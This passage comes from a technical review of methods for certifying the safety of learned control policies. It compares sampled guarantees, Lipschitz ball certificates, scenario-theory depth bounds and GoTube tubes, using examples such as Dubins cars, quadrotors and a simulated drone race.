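At this fixed spatial resolution, the number of rollouts that sampling needs also grows exponentially with dimension. It is about 37 times the lower limit on the number of balls, because ln(10¹⁶) is about 37, and sampling still can't rule out smaller unsafe regions that a ball certificate would exclude. Sampling avoids exponential growth only if the designer accepts a bound on the total unsafe volume, wherever that volume lies.

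### Longer horizons and unstable dynamics

A longer horizon makes each rollout proportionally longer but leaves N unchanged. The sampled bound has no term for instability. If small differences grow quickly, the learned policy may fail more often, and those failures will appear in the test results. However, an error in the simulator's model also grows along each run.

For ball certificates, the horizon and the dimension multiply each other's effect. In the drone example with w = 0.1, consider a nominal trajectory that runs exactly along the gate's axis, and only the condition that the drone must be within 0.3 m of that axis. After t steps, the largest ball that can pass has a radius of

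ρ = (0.3 − drift from disturbances) / L_x^t

The radius is 0.105 after ten steps and 0.039 after 15. This reduction raises the number of balls needed to cover a 12-dimensional region by a factor of (0.105/0.039)¹², or about 160,000. The five extra steps, which span half a second, add 50% to the simulation time of a sampled correction. From step 19 on, the drift from disturbances alone exceeds 0.3 m, so no ball passes at any radius. If L_x is below 1, a longer horizon need not reduce the radius.

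The tighter bounds described earlier delay this growth, but repeated set calculations usually add some excess at every step. Shen and Chou note that this excess can accumulate over long horizons in their method too. Reachability tools counter it by re-centring and re-scaling the set during the calculation.

Proofs based on the residual depend less strongly on the horizon. In CARe, the error bound of Solanki and colleagues, a residual of at most 0.1 m per second adds 10 cm to the possible error in the value for each second of horizon. After 2.5 seconds, the error could equal the radius of the Dubins car's disc. Givens and colleagues prove a similar linear rate for their deliberately cautious equation, whose exact solution is below the true value by at most the chosen residual margin times the remaining time. Yang and colleagues' method, which proves that no trajectory leaves the learned set,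 does not involve the horizon.

### Network size

The number of neurons affects a sampled bound or a ball certificate only through the time it takes to run the network, but it often determines whether a solver can finish a proof. The DeepReach networks above have 1,536 sine neurons, almost 100 times as many as the 16 neurons for which CARe's solver needed up to an hour and a half per proof.

Yang and colleagues' value networks have 64 ReLU neurons. To prove that the next state stays in the set, the solver must represent the value network at two successive states and, for nonlinear systems, a 64-neuron network for the dynamics, for a total of 192 neurons. Most of the 2¹⁹² possible activation patterns never occur, and the solver can exclude many others in groups, so the number that do occur matters more. They estimated a lower bound on this number by counting the distinct activation patterns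 at a million random states, and found that verification time depends closely on it.

According to Yang and colleagues, verification time also typically grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Their nine systems are too different to show this clearly, but the search for counterexamples before the final proof did become harder in higher dimensions. Retraining took 1,200 iterations for the double integrator and 25,200 for the six-variable robot arm, because counterexamples are sparser in a larger space and a gradient search often misses the last few.

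### Lost safe volume

Neither the sample size nor the number of balls indicates how much of the true safe set a method will keep. Geometry suggests that losses grow with dimension. If the safe set is a unit cube, a ball of radius 0.1 fits inside it only when the ball's centre is at least 0.1 from every face. In n dimensions, these centres fill 0.8ⁿ of the cube, which is 51% in three dimensions, 13% in nine and 7% in 12. The balls cover more of the cube than their centres do, but the calculation shows how a fixed margin in every variable removes most of a high-dimensional volume.

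The 26% loss for three Dubins cars fits this pattern, but it comes from a different problem than the smaller losses for one car. Givens and colleagues offer a better comparison because they posed the same pursuit between two aircraft in three and in six state variables. In each version, they drew 200,000 random points in state and time and measured the residual on its unsafe side. They then computed a limit that, with 99.9% confidence, holds for 99% of the sampling distribution, and enlarged the BRT as if that limit held everywhere.

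| | Three variables | Six variables |
|---|---|---|
| True BRT, share of the state space | 8.6% | 7.4% |
| Enlarged BRT, DeepReach | 11.6% | 12.9% |
| Enlarged BRT, conservative training | 9.7% | 9.4% |

With DeepReach, the enlarged BRT was 34% larger than the true one in three variables and 75% larger in six. With Givens and colleagues' conservative training, the excess rose from 12% to 28%. The sample size and training schedule were the same, so the increase comes from a less accurate network. The enlarged sets carry no formal guarantee, because the remaining 1% of the distribution may contain larger residuals. Givens and colleagues again used 200,000 samples for the three cars and for a quadrotor with 13 state variables. DeepReach's residual limit was 0.018 for the three-variable pursuit, 0.083 for the three cars and 0.231 for the quadrotor.

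### Better training with model predictive control

If accuracy causes the loss, better training should reduce it. Feng and colleagues tested this with a variant of DeepReach that learns partly from model predictive control (MPC), a technique that plans a sequence of controls by simulating its consequences. Park and Tu describe the variant as a recent state-of-the-art solver. It creates its training labels as follows:

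1. Draw a random state and starting time.
2. Simulate 100 control sequences, produced by adding random changes to a nominal sequence.
3. Keep the sequence with the largest rollout margin, make it the new nominal sequence, and repeat for ten rounds.
4. Use the best margin as an approximate value, and add further labels from the later states on the same trajectory.

Like any rollout margin, a label from a complete run cannot exceed the true value, except through time-step error. The network first trains on these labels alone and then on labels and residuals together, while the horizon grows as in the original DeepReach. Every 0.2 seconds of horizon, the program creates new labels from short simulations, using the learned value at the end of each one to estimate what follows. These new labels can be too high if the network overestimates that value. In the last phase, the loss gives 100 times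 the usual weight to states that the network classifies as safe although their label is negative.

Feng and colleagues then applied Lin and Bansal's sampled correction with ε = 10⁻³ and β = 10⁻¹⁶. The table gives the verified volumes for the same network architecture with and without MPC labels.

| System | State variables | Plain DeepReach | With MPC labels | Training time with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
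| Racing car | 7 | 0% | 76.08% | 5 hours |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 71.26% | 93.69% | 3 hours |
| Publisher and subscribers | 40 | 38.21% | 97.14% | 2.8 hours |

The percentages have different bases. For the quadrotor, they are shares of the whole state space. The obstacle takes up 3.09% of that space, so the verified set contains at least 96.7% of the states that could be safe. For the 40-variable system, they are shares of the true BRT, which here contains the states that can reach a goal. For the car, they are probably relative to the states on the track. They cannot be shares of the state space, because Feng and colleagues list 167% for a competing method, whose unverified set overlaps heavily with the area off the track.

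The seven-variable car was the hardest of the three problems. Its tyres slip, its track is complicated and its acceleration limits change with speed. The verified volume was zero with 150,000 starting states for the labels, and reached 76% with 300,000. For the quadrotor, 5,000 starting states were enough to reach 89.8%. Feng and colleagues conclude that the amount of computation depends mainly on the problem's complexity and less on the number of variables.

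The 40-variable result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. One "publisher" variable influences 39 "subscriber" variables, which do not influence one another. The true solution can therefore be assembled from the solutions to two-variable problems, which is how Feng and colleagues checked their answer. Such a repetitive structure may be much easier for a network to learn than 40 variables that all interact. The quadrotor is a better test because it is a large system without this structure.

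All three guarantees cover one second and assume no disturbances. Feng and colleagues also ran the car for 25 seconds with a safety filter, from 30 starting states in the verified set. It never left the track, whereas the unfiltered controller crashed every time. Thirty successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5% at 95% confidence, but they suggest the filter remains useful well beyond one second.

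### The largest verified systems

The next table lists what appear to be the largest systems for which each approach has published results.

| Approach | State variables | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled correction | 40, separable | 97.14% of the true BRT | Feng and colleagues |
| Sampled correction | 13 | 93.69% of the state space | Feng and colleagues |
| Ball certificates | 12 | Individual balls of radius 0.1 | Li and colleagues |
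| Proof that no trajectory leaves the learned set | 6, linear dynamics | 40% of the policy's safe states | Yang and colleagues |
| Proof that no trajectory leaves the learned set | 5, fitted nonlinear dynamics | 87% of the policy's safe states | Yang and colleagues |
| Proved value error bound | 2 | An error of at most 0.243 | Solanki and colleagues |

Shen and Chou report sound reachable sets for systems with up to 72 state variables. Their method bounds where a machine can go under one plan or controller and does not verify a learned value function. Like the ball certificates, it handles many variables by staying close to one trajectory. According to Yang and colleagues, earlier proofs for learned safety certificates mostly covered systems with fewer than four state variables, and reached eight only for systems described by a single scalar equation.

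These rows come from different machines, policies and regions, so they cannot show how much safe volume a designer loses by requiring a worst-case proof instead of a sampled one. No published study appears to have run both methods on the same learned value function. Givens and colleagues cite both as ways to bound a network's error but compute only a sampled bound. Li and colleagues compare their policy with other learned policies and do not apply the sampled correction to it.

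The experiment would be feasible with existing tools, because the ball test works with any DeepReach policy. For the three Dubins cars, an initial offset in the state grows by a factor of at most e^0.6, or about 1.82, in one second, and the distance between two cars changes by up to √2 per unit change in the state. Therefore, if every pair of cars stays at least 26 cm farther apart than the collision distance throughout a run, the run would certify a ball of radius 0.1 around its starting state. Testing balls around random states from Lin and Bansal's corrected set would show what share of the set a deterministic certificate could also confirm.

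## Methods that combine sampling with Lipschitz bounds

A sampled guarantee limits the total volume of failing states but not how badly any one of them fails. Adding a Lipschitz constant can limit the severity too, because a state that fails badly must be surrounded by other failing states, and if it failed badly enough, their volume would exceed the permitted total.

### From a share of failures to a depth

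Suppose the rollout margin J has Lipschitz constant L, and some state in the set S has J = −η, so its trajectory cuts a distance η into the hazard. Every state within η/L of it then has J ≤ 0. This failing ball has volume V_n(η/L)ⁿ, where V_n is the volume of the unit ball in n dimensions. If at most a share ε of S fails and the ball lies inside S, then

η ≤ L (ε · vol(S) / V_n)^(1/n)

The table gives this limit for a cube of volume 1 with L = 1 and ε = 10⁻³. At a corner of the cube, only a fraction 1/2ⁿ of the ball lies inside, which doubles the limit.

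| State variables | Deepest possible failure, away from the edges | At a corner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 9 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 12 | 0.55 | 1.1 |

Halving the limit requires making ε 8 times smaller in three dimensions and 4,096 times smaller in 12. But the exponent depends only on the number of variables that affect the margin. If only four of the 12 do, the limit is 0.12 instead of 0.55.

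Under a DeepReach policy that switches abruptly, J has no finite Lipschitz constant L, but the argument still applies to the true value V. Since J never exceeds V, the share of S with V ≤ 0 is also at most ε. V has a Lipschitz constant because two nearby states can use the same controls. For the Dubins car with a one-second horizon, this constant is at most e^0.3, or about 1.35.

If S covers a 2 m by 2 m area and all headings, ε = 10⁻³ limits the depth to about 25 cm. This limit adds no information, because the disc's radius is 25 cm and no trajectory can go deeper than that. A clean batch of 3,684,118 rollouts, which supports ε = 10⁻⁵, lowers the limit to 5.3 cm. For three Dubins cars with nine state variables, the same batch gives a limit of about 1.4 m, which is also uninformative because two cars can violate their minimum distance by at most 25 cm.

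When the limit is small, a designer can use it to rule out unsafe states by counting a run as a failure if its margin is η or less. Every run in a ball of radius η/L around an unsafe state would fail this stricter test, so if the ball fills more than a fraction ε of S, the unsafe state cannot exist. With 3.7 million runs without a failure and a required clearance of 5.3 cm, every state of the single Dubins car that lies more than 0.04 from the edge of S is safe. The only remaining statistical risk is β. However, the proof shows only that some control keeps the car safe, not that the learned policy does.

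### What scenario theory proves about depth

Kanamori and Takeda (2010), in *Worst-Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty*, study optimisation problems with infinitely many constraints, of which the solver uses only a random sample. They prove a bound on how far the solution can violate an unseen constraint. In the reachability problem, the starting states play the role of the constraints. For a ball-shaped set, a point has the smallest neighbourhood inside the set when it lies on the surface, so they compute the bound for a worst violation there.

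In their example, the set has radius 1, L is 1, and the samples follow a truncated normal distribution. With ε = 0.001, the limit is 0.14 in 3 dimensions, 0.58 in 10 and 0.83 in 20. With ε = 0.009, which needs a ninth of the samples, the limit in 20 dimensions is 0.96, so the additional samples help very little.

Kanamori and Takeda also cover less regular shapes, provided the set contains a ball from which every point of the set is visible. Their limit for ε = 0.001 then rises from 0.14 to 0.31 in three dimensions, and from 0.58 to 1.04 in ten. A safe set cut out by a threshold on a neural network may not meet this condition, because it can have thin spikes or separate islands. A deep failure inside a thin spike has little of S near it, so a small ε doesn't exclude it.

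Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros (2013) give a more general version in *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach*. If every ball of radius r around a point of the set has probability at least g(r), the violation is at most L g⁻¹(ε), where g⁻¹ is the inverse function of g. In n dimensions g(r) shrinks like rⁿ, so the number of samples needed for a given bound on the violation grows exponentially with n. They consider this growth inherent to the approach.

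They also construct a problem with one decision variable whose sampled solution violates the full problem with probability one, however many samples the solver uses. The worst constraint in that problem is a single point, which random samples never hit. For the same reason, the stricter test above needs a clearance η greater than zero. The depth limit also does not constrain the correction level δ. A state that only just fails may have almost no failing neighbours, so every sample can miss it even if its learned value is high.

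### Estimating drift from sampled pairs

Smith and colleagues work in the opposite direction. They keep the ball certificate of Li and colleagues but estimate the drift between nearby trajectories by simulation:

1. Draw a state uniformly from the region of interest and a second state from the ball of radius ρ around it.
2. Simulate the learned policy from the first state, and replay the recorded controls from the second.
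3. Measure the distance between the two trajectories at every step.
4. Repeat for N pairs, and let Δ*_t be the largest distance at step t.

The rest of the certificate stays the same, with Δ*_t in place of the Lipschitz bound Δ_t. The states that pass form the global certified set.

The gain in the drone race is modest if both drones are treated as double integrators. For a trajectory along the gate's axis with ρ = 0.1, L_r = √2 and no disturbance, the gate condition passes up to step 15 with the Lipschitz bound and up to step 16 with the exact worst-case drift. It would typically pass up to about step 18 with the largest drift among 158 random pairs. Sampling allows more steps than the exact calculation only because few random offsets point in the worst direction, so Δ*_t usually underestimates the worst-case drift. For linear dynamics like these, an engineer can compute the exact drift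 from a matrix and keep a deterministic guarantee.

Li and colleagues allow the opponent's acceleration to deviate, and this disturbance has a larger effect, reducing the 15 steps to six. Smith and colleagues leave out the disturbance and assume that the opponent follows a known controller. The sampled estimate is more useful for nonlinear machines, where exact drift is hard to compute and a Lipschitz bound may be very loose.

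### Whether 158 pairs cover every time step

Smith and colleagues use ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001. With these values and one decision variable, the scenario formula gives (2/0.1)(ln 1000 + 1), or about 158 pairs.

One decision variable covers the drift limit at one time step, but the certificate relies on the limits at all steps up to arrival. A new pair could respect the limit at step 10 and break the limit at step 25, and the proof doesn't allow for this when it extends the per-step statement to the whole trajectory. The grid check simulates 30 steps. With one decision variable for each step's limit, the same formula requires (2/0.1)(ln 1000 + 30), or about 740 pairs. The exact binomial condition behind the formula requires about 490. With only 158 pairs, the exact condition supports ε ≈ 0.29 instead of 0.1.

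The actual error is probably much smaller, because a pair that drifts far by step 20 usually also drifts far by step 25. If three pairs set all 30 limits, a ranking argument suggests that a new pair would break one of them about 2% of the time. The designer can also avoid the problem by choosing the shape of the drift curve in advance and estimating only its scale. For each pair, the program records the largest ratio of the measured distance to the curve at any step. The largest of these ratios sets the scale. Since the scale is a single number, 158 pairs cover every step at once.

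Even with the corrected sample size, the guarantee is hard to use. It limits the share of all random pairs in which the first state passes and its neighbour is unsafe. If that limit is 10% and only 30% of the states pass, up to a third of the neighbours of passing states may be unsafe. If fewer than 10% pass, all of those neighbours may be unsafe.

### The local ball and the fallback controller

The global set leaves out many states from which the policy would succeed, so when the drone is outside it, Smith and colleagues look for a certified ball nearby. They centre the ball on the closest point of the global set's boundary and run the sampling loop described earlier. Whenever a batch of 158 states contains failures, they shrink the radius to the distance from the centre to the nearest failing state. They stop when a batch has no failures.

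An ε of 0.1 is a weak bound for this purpose. If the ball spans all 12 state variables, a concentric ball with 83% of the radius contains only a tenth of the volume, so the policy could fail from every state in that inner ball without violating the guarantee. If only the two horizontal position coordinates vary, the same is true of an inner ball with 32% of the radius.

Let L be the Lipschitz constant of V. A single run from the centre of a ball of radius r, with a margin above Lr, proves that every state in the ball is safe. To rule out unsafe states everywhere in a 12-dimensional ball by sampling with ε = 0.1, all 158 runs would need a margin slightly above Lr. At this sample size, random testing adds nothing to a worst-case claim and helps only if the designer accepts that some states in the ball may fail.

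The full controller has four modes:

- If the drone is already in the goal region, a planner keeps it there.
- If the drone is in the global certified set, the learned policy flies it.
- If the drone is in an accepted local ball, the learned policy also flies it.
- Otherwise, the planner steers it towards the nearest certified set.

The planner is model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which simulates many random variations of a control sequence and favours those with the lowest cost. In the last mode, MPPI starts its search from the learned policy's controls. Smith and colleagues give no safety guarantee for this mode. The drone can recover only if it can reach a certified state, and there is no proof that the planner will get it there safely.

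### Results from the drone race

Smith and colleagues trained the policy in 30 minutes and computed the drift limits in less than a second. In flight, the program tests the global certificate on a grid of 468 horizontal positions spaced 0.1 m apart, using the opponent's current state, so it has to repeat the test as the opponent moves. They timed the program over the same 50 simulated flights on a workstation with an Nvidia RTX 4080 graphics card.

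| Task | Mean time | Share of control steps |
|---|---|---|
| Global check on the grid | 77.1 ms | 46% |
| Local ball | 47.3 ms | 47% |
| Fallback planner | 158.4 ms | 38% |
| Whole calculation | 125.6 ms | 100% |

The average calculation took longer than the 100 ms available in each control step. The standard deviation of 143.3 ms suggests that some calculations took several times as long. A real drone would need faster code, a coarser check or a precomputed certificate. Smith and colleagues note that storing the full 12-dimensional certificate would reduce the global check to a lookup, given enough memory.

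The program tried the local check in 47% of steps. In 38% of steps, it used the fallback, which flies the drone with a controller that has no guarantee. The fallback runs only after the local check has failed, so about four out of five local checks did not certify the drone's current state.

In the main test, Smith and colleagues simulated flights from 500 random starting states and counted how often the drone got through the gate safely before its opponent. Their framework had the highest success rate, although they report the rates only in a bar chart. It did better than MPPI and a reinforcement learning policy, each with and without a safety filter. It also did better than MPPI with penalties for unsafe states, MPPI that started from the learned policy's controls, and a version of the framework without the learned policy.

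These results support switching between a learned policy and a planner, but they do not test the certificates, because the starting states came from a large bounded region and the fallback was in control part of the time. A more direct test would start flights from random states in the certified sets and compare the failure rate with ε.

The comparison also omits a simpler rule, which is to simulate the learned policy from the drone's current state at every step and call the planner only when the rollout fails. The simulated race has no disturbances, so one successful rollout proves that the policy succeeds from that state. Unlike a single rollout, the certified sets give the planner a target and allow for errors in the measured state. The experiment does not show how much these advantages contribute to the success rate.

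### GoTube and estimated Lipschitz constants

An earlier line of work kept Lipschitz bounds but used random samples to decide where to apply them. In *On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees*, Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues (2020) enclose in a tube all trajectories that start in a given ball. For each time, they search the ball's surface for the starting state that drifts farthest from the central trajectory. Searching the surface is enough because smooth dynamics map the boundary of the starting ball to the boundary of the reached set. A Lipschitz bound rules out a larger drift within a small patch around each sampled point, so the search can skip that patch.

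They computed the Lipschitz constants with interval arithmetic, which tracks guaranteed upper and lower limits through every calculation. When Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *GoTube*, implemented this method, it took too long even for a Dubins car. Their replacement, GoTube, estimates the constants from samples. Let d(x) be the drift from a sampled point x, and m the largest drift found so far. GoTube sets the tube's radius to μm, with a safety factor μ such as 1.1. It then finds the patch radius r around x from

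λr + κr² = μm − d(x)

Here λ is the rate at which the drift can change at x, and κ is a statistical upper estimate of how fast λ changes between points. The left-hand side bounds how much the drift can grow within the patch, and the right-hand side is how much it can grow before exceeding the tube's radius. GoTube adds samples until the patches cover enough of the surface for the chosen confidence.

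With 20,000 samples and one hour of computing, GoTube enclosed 40 seconds of a Dubins car's motion at 99% confidence. The deterministic tools in the comparison failed after about 20 seconds because their overestimates accumulated. GoTube also produced ten-second tubes for a pole-balancing cart controlled by a neural network, while the best deterministic tool produced a one-second tube. The largest system had 16 state variables.

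GoTube avoids accumulated error because it measures the drift at each time directly from simulations. But its confidence level applies to each time separately, so, as with the 30 steps in the drone race, the confidence that the bounds hold at all times together may be lower. The estimate of κ can also be too low if the samples miss a region where the drift changes abruptly. Gruenbacher and colleagues acknowledge that the computing effort grows exponentially with dimension, and that the number of samples can become very large when μ is close to 1.

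A DeepReach policy that switches abruptly would violate GoTube's assumption of smooth dynamics. Replaying recorded controls, as the ball certificate does, would avoid this problem. GoTube could then replace the Lipschitz drift bound for a single ball, but the guarantee would be only statistical.

*TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) uses GoTube to decide when a policy in training should hand control to an expert. It computes a tube around the expert's trajectories once, before training, and the expert takes over when the learner strays too far from the tube's centre. In simulated tasks such as walking and balancing, this required fewer handovers than a method that trains a separate network to detect doubtful situations. The check takes little computation because it only compares the current state with a stored tube. However, a learner inside the tube may still make a mistake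 that the expert would not, because the tube only describes where the expert usually goes.

### Screening by sampling, deciding by proof

Smith and colleagues use sampled guarantees for both the global set and the final decision in flight. A designer could instead use sampling to find a large set that is mostly safe, and a worst-case proof to decide whether to trust the policy at the current state.

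Lin and Bansal's sampled correction suits the first task because its sample size does not grow with dimension. The ball certificate suits the second because only the ball around the current state has to be checked during flight. Li and colleagues suggest building this check into an existing safety filter.

Such a system could work as follows:

1. Before the mission, compute a corrected safe set by sampling, and plan a route through it.
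2. Run the ball certificate on random states from the set to estimate how often it will pass.
3. In flight, check the ball around the current state and store the certified controls.
4. If a later check fails, continue with the stored controls while the planner looks for a state that passes.

In this arrangement, a violation fraction of 1% or even 10% may be acceptable. If the sampled set contains an unsafe state, the ball certificate rejects it, as long as its model and constants are right. The mistake causes a detour or a delay instead of a crash, provided the machine still has certified controls to play back. Once it has used them up, it is no safer than a machine without a certificate. The first check therefore has to pass before the machine sets off, and the planner has to find the next certified state before the certified controls run out.

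The second step measures how practical the system is. If 300 of 10,000 random states fail the ball test, then with 99.9% confidence the test will reject at most 3.6% of states drawn in the same way. States along real flights may have a different rejection rate, so it is better to draw the test states from simulated missions. A high rejection rate would mean that the machine depends on its fallback too often, as the drone did in the simulated race.

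Muenprasitivej and Aksaray's route planner combines a proved bound on wind drift with sampled starting states. It protects against the worst gust from most starting states, whereas a ball certificate checked in flight protects the machine's current state. No published experiment appears to have combined a sampled safe set with deterministic ball checks in flight, so it remains unclear how often the checks would pass.
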